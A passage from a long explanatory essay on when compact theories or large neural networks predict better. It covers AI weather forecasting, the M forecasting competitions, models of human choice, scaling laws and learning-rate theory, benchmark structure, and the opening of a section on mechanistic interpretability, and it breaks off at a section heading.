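Weather forecasting has a compact theory that works. The equations for the motion, heat and moisture of air fit on a page, and supercomputers solve them for millions of small boxes of atmosphere. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network with 37 million parameters, learned from 39 years of weather data to predict conditions six hours ahead. It used the current conditions and those from six hours earlier, and repeated this step to produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. A successor called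 GenCast, which predicts a range of possible outcomes, was more accurate than the Centre's equivalent model on 97 percent of 1,320 measures.

Weather services now use such networks every day. The European Centre began using its own in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 percent over physical models on some measures. The American weather service followed in December 2025 and said that its network needed 0.3 percent of the computing power of its physical model. It also said that the network predicted the paths of tropical storms better than the physical model did, but their strength worse.

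The networks still depend on physical models. They learn from a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre made by combining observations with a physical model, and most need a similar reconstruction of current conditions to start a forecast. They also do worse on events outside the range of their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that the European physical model still predicted record heat, cold and wind more accurately than the leading networks, which tended to underestimate them. When Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a network's training data, it failed to predict any storms of that strength. A physical model should be more reliable for a storm stronger than any on record because its equations still hold.

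### The forecasting competitions

The statistician Spyros Makridakis has spent more than 40 years testing methods for forecasting things like sales, prices and populations. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods beat complex ones on 111 series of past data. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the published comments expressed more disbelief than curiosity. Makridakis responded by organising open competitions, now known as the M competitions, in which experts could enter their own methods.

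| Competition | Data | Most accurate entry |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 series | No single winner; simple methods did about as well as complex ones |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 series | The Theta method, a simple formula |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 series | A formula combined with a neural network |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 series of Walmart sales | Boosted trees |
| M6 (2022–23) | 100 shares and funds | Hardly anything beat an even guess |

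The usual simple method is exponential smoothing, which predicts a weighted average of past values and gives older values less weight. With $y_t$ as the latest value and $\ell_t$ as the forecast for the next one,

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, this is the rule that beat Google Flu Trends. The Theta method won in 2000, and Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah soon showed that it amounts to exponential smoothing plus a steady trend, although it had looked more elaborate.

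The winner in 2018, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined smoothing formulas for each series with a neural network that learned from many series at once. He beat the average of three smoothing methods by almost 10 percent. But the six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than that average, and five did worse than repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment.

Two years later, machine learning won outright in the M5 competition, where teams forecast the sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. The winner beat the best smoothing method by 22 percent. Machine learning did better this time partly because of the data. Most series in the earlier competitions had little to do with each other, so a flexible model had to learn each one from perhaps a hundred values. Walmart's products are all affected by prices, promotions and holidays, and a model that learns from all of them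 together has tens of millions of values to work with. Even so, only 7.5 percent of the 5,507 teams beat the best smoothing method.

The date of a comparison therefore matters. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 97 comparisons in which complex methods increased error by 27 percent on average. That review predates nearly all of machine learning's successes in forecasting, so it is weak evidence today outside the kinds of data it covered.

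The most recent completed competition shows that the methods still didn't predict everything well. Entrants estimated the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would finish in each fifth of a ranking by returns. Giving every fifth a probability of 20 percent scores 0.160, where lower is better. Fewer than a quarter of the teams beat that over the whole year, and the best score was about 0.156. Anyone who finds a pattern in share prices can profit by trading on it, which tends to remove the pattern.

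### Human choice

Researchers disagree most about the results for human decisions, which each side can cite as support. Economists and psychologists have compact theories of how people choose between gambles. In prospect theory, for example, losses weigh more heavily than gains and people exaggerate small probabilities. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices from more than 14,000 people on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than anyone had before. They trained neural networks with different constraints to predict these choices. The most restricted had to value each outcome and weight each probability separately, as prospect theory does, while the least restricted could use any feature of either gamble.

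The classic theories did well with little data but stopped improving as the data grew. The unrestricted network needed much more data but eventually predicted best. Peterson and colleagues then studied what it had learned and built a smaller model, in which people switch between two ways of valuing outcomes and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the gambles. This model predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network. It is more complicated than prospect theory but still simple enough to explain in a paragraph.

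There are two reasons for caution. The networks predicted what proportion of people would choose each gamble, and averaging over people removes much of the noise that would have favored the simple theories. Some of the gain may be specific to the experiment. In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on these online choices predicted choices in a laboratory data set less well, apparently because the online participants had chosen more randomly.

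Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a much larger model. They further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. On participants it had not seen, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised theories that psychologists had developed for each task. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 64 percent and 57 percent for the choices people actually made. Centaur also predicted choices better than the theories when the researchers changed a task's cover story or added a third option.

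Critics accept most of these figures but doubt that they make Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test and found that it could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give a particular answer. Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the earlier answers and too little on the task instructions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur acted as a participant, with its own choices fed back in, its behaviour drifted away from that of real people. Predicting a person's next choice from their real previous ones is easier, because each real choice keeps the model's errors from building up.

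These objections weaken the claim that Centaur simulates people, but they don't affect its predictions for familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur for a more modest purpose, to improve an existing theory. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the theory predicted badly, and used them to revise the theory. The result was a short model of one task that predicted about as well as Centaur.

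Small models sometimes predict as well as much larger ones. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar studied tasks in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. They modeled these choices with recurrent networks that carried only one to four numbers forward from each trial to the next. In six well-known tasks, these networks often predicted individual choices better than the standard theories and matched networks many times larger.

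If a network carries only one number from trial to trial, its strategy is easy to plot. In a task with two options, the number can represent how strongly the animal currently prefers the left one. Each trial has four possible results (left or right, rewarded or not), so four curves showing how the number changes after each result describe the whole strategy. In a standard theory with a fixed learning rate, the curves are straight lines. The fitted curves bend, which means the animal learns faster or slower depending on how strong its preference already is. The network has dozens of parameters and the standard theories usually have fewer than ten, so the network is less parsimonious by that count. But its strategy can still be drawn as four simple curves, and they show a change in learning speed that the standard theories had missed.

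### Why the results differ

Rudin's distinction between noisy and noiseless problems explains many of these results, but not all. Predicting the next word of a text is a noisy problem, since a sentence can usually continue in several ways, but very large networks are by far the best at it. Noise shrinks the advantage of a detailed model, but even a small advantage is worth having when there is enough data to learn the details correctly. Language models are trained on trillions of words, while the sociologists had outcomes for about 2,100 families and six times as many variables.

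The number of causes also matters. A protein's shape depends on hundreds of amino acids, and a formula that used only the four most predictive would be useless. Many things probably affect a child's grades too, but most are related to each other and to the child's earlier grades, so a few variables carry most of the information in the rest. Dubova and colleagues add that simple models suit a system whose workings are self-contained and don't change with context.

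Whether a complex or a simple model predicts better can depend on how stable the system is. Air obeys the same laws as it did 39 years ago, so a network can learn from all of the past weather. Flu seasons and search habits change, which makes old data misleading and gives an advantage to a simple rule that ignores it. Castle argues that a large model could have the same advantage if its builders made it adapt. The weather networks still had trouble with record-breaking heat, because stable laws don't guarantee familiar conditions.

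### Limits of the model and limits of the data

When every model predicts badly, the fault may lie in the data. The noise term in the bias-variance formula is a limit that no model can beat. For a given set of measured variables $x$, it equals

$$E\left[\text{Var}(y \mid x)\right]$$

which is the variation among cases that look identical in the data. A better model can approach this limit, but only new measurements can lower it. A shortage of cases is a separate problem, because it can keep every model above the limit even when the variables are good.

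In some experiments, researchers can measure the limit. If hundreds of people price the same lottery ticket, the average of their answers is the best possible prediction for the next person. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues used this to define a theory's completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{lowest possible error}}$$

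For one set of simple lotteries, prospect theory was about 95 percent complete. Its individual predictions were still far from exact because people disagree about what a lottery is worth, but a neural network could have removed at most the remaining 5 percent of the avoidable error. Peterson and colleagues found more room for improvement because their gambles were much more varied.

Nobody can measure the limit this way for the Fragile Families data, because no two families gave the same answers to nearly 13,000 questions. Salganik and colleagues have indirect evidence that better algorithms wouldn't have helped much. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and they mostly failed on the same families. This doesn't show that children's lives are unpredictable, since all the teams used the same variables and the same small number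 of families. Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and attributed the poor predictions both to events the surveys had never recorded and to having too few cases to learn from.

This distinction changes what the contests imply for the four views. People who expect simple theories to predict better can cite the ties in sociology and criminal justice, but the data there may have been too poor for a better theory to predict more accurately. A tie is still a good reason to use the simple model, which takes fewer resources and is easier to check. People who think theories must be large can cite the contests that large models won, where data were plentiful and many details mattered. But they haven't shown that the large model is the smallest that would predict well enough, and Peterson, Binz and Ji-An's groups all found much smaller models that did nearly as well.

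The contests partly support the idea that simple patterns appear when detail is ignored. In the M5 competition, a store's total sales were much easier to predict than sales of a single product. But complex models had a larger advantage on the totals, because averaging removed noise that had hidden real patterns. So coarse-graining can make a system easier to predict even when the best model of it is still complex.

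Weather forecasting is probably the most instructive case for people who want to find regularities before mechanisms. Neural networks that learned regularities from past data, without equations for how air moves, now forecast better than physical models on most days. Physical models still do better on days hotter, colder or windier than any on record.

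## Do simple laws hold for neural networks as a whole?

Researchers can train neural networks of several sizes, plot their errors, and search for a formula that fits, much as Balmer did with spectral lines. Simon and colleagues argue that the formulas found so far are the beginnings of a science, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe, mostly using averages over many weights and examples, how training changes a network, and it would make numerical predictions that are easy to check by experiment.

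They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal parts) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary.

They see complexity as the main obstacle. Researchers know the rule that changes each weight and can record every weight at every step, which nobody can do for a brain or an economy. But the rule acts on billions of weights at once, and there is no good description of the data that drive it.

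Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that a theory is possible anyway. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become easier to analyse when their width or depth goes to infinity. Some measured quantities, such as the loss, follow short formulas. Theorists have worked out how to adjust certain training settings as a network grows. And networks with different designs often end up similar.

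The smallest example of the first kind has two weights in a row and turns an input $x$ into $w_2w_1x$. Suppose that the correct multiplier is $s$, that both weights start at the same small value, and that training moves each one down the slope of the error $\frac12(s-w_1w_2)^2$. The product $a=w_1w_2$ then follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

so it grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at $s$. If $a$ starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 4 after about 1.0 units of time, but takes about 3.5 units to get halfway to a target of 1. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that much larger networks of this linear kind, given suitable starting weights, also learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which looks similar. However, the solvable case leaves out the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks depend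 on, so it suggests an explanation without proving one.

### A formula for the loss

The best-known regularities are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

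Here $L$ is the loss on new text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink.

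Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimate the five constants as

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives a loss of $1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974$. At this loss, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14 percent. Unlimited parameters and data would raise that to only about 16 percent.

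The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent less data. The extra parameters reduce the second term by $\alpha$ percent, and the missing data increase the third term by $\beta$ percent. The best division is therefore where

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^\alpha} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

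For Chinchilla the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so its 20 tokens per parameter were close to ideal.

DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, used about as much training computation as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training data. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. When Hoffmann's team tested the two models, Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark despite being a quarter of the size. This was a good test of the approach, because both models were much larger than any used in the fit. The result also overturned a 2020 scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had concluded that most additional computation should go into larger networks. Later researchers traced the disagreement partly to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters.

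### How well the constants are known

Hoffmann's team had published different constants. Besiroglu and colleagues suspected a mistake. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper, where each dot's colour encoded the loss, and refitted the formula.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| $A$ | 406 | 482 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
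| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Loss given for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The team also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28 in its paper, which alone increases the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed that the stated uncertainty was implausibly small. Estimating one of the quantities that precisely would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

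Chinchilla was unaffected, because Hoffmann's team had also estimated the best division of computation in two other ways, and both gave about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that this recommended ratio still held, so it was more reliable than the constants.

This makes sense if the formula is a sloppy model, whose predictions depend on only a few combinations of its parameters. Raising $B$ and $\beta$ together hardly changes the curve over the range of the data, so the data can't determine either one accurately. The corrected value of $B$ has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value.

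A small error in the predicted loss could also make an estimate of the computation needed to reach a target loss wrong by a factor of ten. The two fits differ by 0.053 in the loss they give for Chinchilla, which is less than 3 percent. But according to the corrected formula, reducing Chinchilla's loss by that much would take about ten times as much computation.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this problem in *Ambiguous Fits*. They took four published sets of training runs and fitted the same five-parameter formula to each with the standard method. Then they looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set. Estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most extreme fits. This was partly because the standard method often misses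 the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

The formula's form is uncertain too. Because it adds the terms for size and data, it implies that doubling the data reduces the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. *Skaling* (2026) combines this formula's separate exponents with the coupling between size and data in Kaplan's law. On one large set of training runs, the new formula reduced the error to about a third for networks larger than those in the fit, and to less than half for larger amounts of data. On the most distant extrapolations it was hardly better. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, training and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and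 that many papers don't report these choices in enough detail to repeat the work.

Scaling laws are still useful if nobody extrapolates them too far. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A company that trains all its models the same way is in a much better position to make such predictions than someone who combines results from different laboratories.

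### Where the exponents come from

Simon and colleagues report that no theory yet reliably predicts the measured exponents across realistic settings. They list proposed explanations, including the number of dimensions along which the data vary and power laws within the task itself, and add that the exponents may also depend on the network's design and the training method. Scaling laws are therefore roughly like Balmer's formula before Bohr explained it, though much less precise.

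Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) take a step towards an explanation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They consider networks limited by their training data, so their theory concerns $\beta$. It uses two measurements of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text.

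The reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose that the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-b}$, and that a predictor with $n$ tokens of context has a loss above the minimum that falls as $n^{-c}$. Correlations estimated from $D$ tokens have random errors of about $D^{-1/2}$. A network can therefore learn real correlations only up to a distance $n^*$ at which the two are equal:

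$$(n^*)^{-b} \approx D^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* \approx D^{1/(2b)}$$

Its remaining excess loss is then about $(n^*)^{-c} = D^{-c/(2b)}$, so the exponent is $c/(2b)$. For example, if $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.25, and ten times as much data removes about 44 percent of the excess loss.

This formula has no adjustable parameters, and Cagnetta and colleagues report that it closely matches the scaling of two kinds of language model that they trained from scratch on two collections of text, one of very simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. These collections are smaller and less varied than the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model, and the theory does not explain $\alpha$. But it does derive a number that would otherwise be fitted from separate measurements, as Bohr did with Balmer's constant.

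The blog post *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, explains why such predictions would matter. The exact value of an exponent isn't very interesting, but it depends on the data, the design and the training method together, so a theory that predicted it correctly would probably have identified what is important about each.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

A second regularity concerns the path that the weights take during training. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far they move at each step. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, the loss in one direction is about $\frac12\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the bottom and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The slope there is $\lambda w$, so one step of training changes $w$ to

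$$w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

If $\eta$ is 0.02 and $\lambda$ is 90, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.8, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other, but the jumps shrink. If $\lambda$ is 110, each step multiplies $w$ by −1.2 and the jumps grow. The jumps shrink when $\lambda$ is just below $2/\eta$, which here is 100, and grow when it is above.

The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the steepest-curving direction. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of ordinary image classifier, using the whole training set at every step. The sharpness rose by itself until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss continued to fall, although one might expect training to fail unless engineers keep the sharpness well below $2/\eta$. With a different learning rate, the sharpness settled at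 the corresponding new value. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

Alex Damian and colleagues later found a mechanism that keeps the sharpness near $2/\eta$. In a real network, the curvature in one direction depends on the other weights. If $v$ is one of those weights, the loss is about $\frac12\lambda(v)w^2$, and its slope with respect to $v$ is $\frac12\lambda'(v)w^2$. The jumps flip the sign of $w$, but $w^2$ stays positive, so gradient descent always moves $v$ towards lower curvature, and moves it faster when the jumps are larger. Once the sharpness drops below $2/\eta$, the jumps shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

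This is a fairly complete example of finding a regularity and then a mechanism that explains it. Cohen and colleagues have since used the mechanism to predict the paths of weights in realistic networks quite accurately. But there is no quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place, except in simplified networks. The theory is also less developed for training on small random batches, which is how most networks are trained. And it is unclear how the sharpness relates to how well a network predicts. *thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests that low sharpness merely accompanies some more basic property of good solutions.

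### Learning rates that carry over to larger networks

Companies can't afford to train a very large network many times to find the best learning rate. They would like to find it on a small network, but with the usual settings the best rate falls as networks get wider.

A simplified calculation shows why. With common training methods, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, $\eta$, at every step, however steep the slope. A unit with $n$ inputs combines the effects of $n$ such moves. Training coordinates them, so they mostly add instead of cancelling, and the unit's output changes by an amount proportional to $\eta n$. Doubling the width therefore doubles the change unless the learning rate is halved. A rate of 0.004 for a layer with 256 units would correspond to 0.000125 for a layer with 8,192.

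Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed a full version of this argument in 2021 by studying networks of infinite width. The result depends on how the initial weights shrink as the width grows. With one choice of scaling, each weight barely moves during training, so the network never develops new features. Yang and Hu's method, maximal update parameterization, sets the scaling so that each training step changes the features by a similar amount at every width. The best base learning rate is then nearly the same for narrow and wide networks.

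In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for a version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much computation as the training. Theory predicted that settings would carry over from small models to large ones before anyone had measured it, which was not the case for scaling laws. But the theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths engineers use.

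### Do different networks learn the same thing?

If networks with different designs learn much the same thing, a theory may be able to ignore many details of the design, as universality allows physicists to do for magnets and fluids. Simon and colleagues cite an experiment in which two image generators with quite different designs turned the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. The experiment compared only the networks' outputs, which they could still produce in different ways.

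Comparing the insides of networks is harder, because the units in one have no counterparts in another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents as similar. They gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they listed the other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly to that picture and the other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that caption, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, and they proposed that all good networks are converging on the same representation of the world. However, the highest overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

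Simon and colleagues note that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure, as Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. Gröger's team corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same networks got when the items were randomly matched. Most of the convergence then disappeared on measures of the overall arrangement of the representations. Vision and language networks still tended to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. So the networks probably share some structure, but much less than a single representation of the world.

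Some similarity also has little to do with the task. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, trained small networks to predict the next value of chaotic systems. Most of each network was random and fixed, and they varied its settings in 100 ways. They scored how little the trained part revealed about those settings, with 1 meaning it revealed nothing. During training, the score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, but it also rose to about 0.85 when they scrambled the values the networks had to predict. Growing similarity between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they have discovered the same facts.

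### From loss to performance on tasks

People who use a language model care whether it can answer questions or write working programs, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Although Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, Chinchilla scored about 7 percentage points higher on an exam covering 57 subjects.

A smooth improvement in loss can produce a sudden improvement on a task. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. This is 11 percent if $p$ is 0.8, 35 percent if it is 0.9 and 60 percent if it is 0.95. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities of large models seem to emerge suddenly because of scoring rules like this one. If so, a more gradual measure would make the improvement easier to predict.

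Schaeffer and others studied a different problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). In a multiple-choice test, a model's answer is usually the option it gives the highest probability. If a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.04 and the most probable wrong one 0.03, it gets the question right. A larger model might give them 0.06 and 0.07 and get the question wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is lower. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of specific wrong answers, which a scaling law for the loss doesn't do.

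*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, examined how often loss predicts performance on tasks. In the data they reanalysed, performance followed a simple trend only 39 percent of the time. In other cases it was erratic, stayed flat or got worse as the loss improved. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

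Some predictions do work. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta predicted what probability the model would assign to the correct answers on a set of science questions, and then how many questions it would get right. The model did only slightly better than predicted. In December 2025 Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported that they could predict accuracy directly from the amount of computation, without using the loss. When they kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, the logarithm of accuracy on several common tests followed a power law in computation, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. But they trained all these models with a consistent method, and Lourie's results suggest that a trend found this way may not hold for other tasks or training data.

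### A few factors behind many benchmarks

Scores on different benchmarks may have a simple structure even when each score is hard to predict from the loss. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum accounted for about 80 percent of the variation, and the first three for about 97 percent. Within each family of models, the first sum rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computation used. They could also use only weaker models and simpler benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that take many steps.

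The research organisation Epoch AI went further in 2025 and described each model with a single number. Its index assumes that a model with capability $C$ gets a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-d)}}$$

on a benchmark with difficulty $d$, where $k$ sets how sharply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Epoch AI also looked for a second factor and found one that mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were relatively good at carrying out long tasks on a computer, and relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images.

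These summaries are useful for prediction, but they give little information about what is inside the models. Two unrelated skills would still produce a single factor if larger models were better at both. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated among schoolchildren of all ages because both grow with age. The number of factors also depends on which benchmarks people include. Epoch AI's second factor seems to reflect one company's training choices, so a company with other priorities could add another factor.

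### A trend that changed speed

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can do. It times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that this length had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling every 207 days.

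In January 2026 METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a new version of its measurements with more tasks, especially long ones. The doubling time was 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The revision hardly changed the long-run average, so the shorter doubling time comes mainly from looking at recent models alone. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that progress seemed faster in 2024.

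The choice of period greatly affects forecasts. Over two years, a doubling time of 207 days multiplies the length of the tasks by about 12, while a doubling time of 89 days multiplies it by about 295. If models can do one-hour tasks today, in two years they would be able to do tasks that take either a long day or about seven weeks of work. Both curves fit the data they came from, and the data don't show which one will continue.

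Unsurprisingly, this trend is less stable than a scaling law. A scaling law relates a network's loss to its size and data, whereas METR's trend relates performance to the date. How fast performance improves depends on how much companies spend and which training methods they invent, and both have changed since 2019. Lucas's warning about economic relations also applies here, because a trend that depends on people's decisions can change when those decisions change.

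### Objections to learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues reply to several objections, including that researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without success. They answer that large, capable networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far too primitive to help explain language models. They agree that a full theory of a language model is a long way off, but say partial theories, such as the rules for learning rates, are already useful.

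The blog review *Quick Paper Review* is more sceptical. Its writer thinks the case that there will be some theory is stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful, but he is not convinced of either. He argues that the work so far has mostly explained known facts and has produced little of practical use. The main exception is the transfer of learning rates, which he says people could also have found by experiment or with a toy model. He later softened his criticism after reading more of the work on infinitely wide networks and concluding that it had made predictions that experiments confirmed.

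The original criticism still applies to much of the field. Companies use scaling laws constantly, but researchers found these by measurement, and theory has added little to them so far. Theory does explain the edge of stability, but the explanation hasn't yet changed how most people train networks. Learning-rate transfer is the clearest case where the theory itself has been useful in practice.

A commenter on the review suggests that theorists have been looking in the wrong place, and that the explanation may lie mainly in the data, because networks with many different designs and training methods work well. Simon and colleagues respond that a theory of data and a theory of learning are both necessary. The reviewer doubts that a satisfactory theory of data must exist, and *thoughts on learning mechanics*, which is sympathetic to the project, says that its writer hasn't found one yet. It is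 encouraging that Cagnetta's group could predict an exponent from two statistics of a text. But those statistics describe how predictable a text is, and two texts could share them while teaching a network different facts.

*Quick Paper Review* also points out that learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithms a particular network has learned. Two networks with the same loss could get the same answer in different ways, and only one of them might be safe to rely on. Simon and colleagues agree that their theory would be too low-level for questions about meaning, and leave those to mechanistic interpretability.

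## Do trained networks contain compact mechanisms?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a particular network gets its answers, a question that learning mechanics leaves open. Researchers have answered it almost completely for a few tiny networks. In large language models, they have found many components they can interpret, but these explain only part of what the models do, and people disagree about whether more work would explain the rest.

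### What the field assumes

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Interpretability researchers usually assume that each feature is a direction in this space. If one direction represents "this text is in French", the arrow extends further in that direction when the text is more clearly French.

They also assume sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. Sparsity would let a network represent many more features than it has units. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so they are nearly perpendicular, and features represented by such directions interfere little unless many are active at once. Researchers call this superposition, and it would explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

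Two further assumptions concern mechanisms. The first is that each mechanism is located in particular parts of the network, so removing those parts disables it and removing others doesn't. The second is that complicated mechanisms are made of simpler ones, so a person can understand the whole by understanding the pieces and how they connect.

All of this could be false, and some of it is too simple. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires two directions instead of one. The models use the circle to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

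*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out what should count as an explanation in this field. An explanation has to concern the network itself, not the larger program around it, which may search the web or run the network many times. It also has to refer to things that exist inside the network, trace causes from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable.

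They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful one also has intermediate steps that match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, long multiplication gives the same products as a pocket calculator, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the calculator.

This definition does not guarantee that a network has an explanation people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network relies on but no person could ever understand. They conjecture, without arguing that it is true, that networks have few important alien concepts, and they say the field can succeed only if this is so. They also hold that a network can be interpreted only to some level of precision, by some measure of precision. So a claim that an explanation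 covers 90 percent of a network means little unless the reader knows what the percentage measures.

### A network that learned to add

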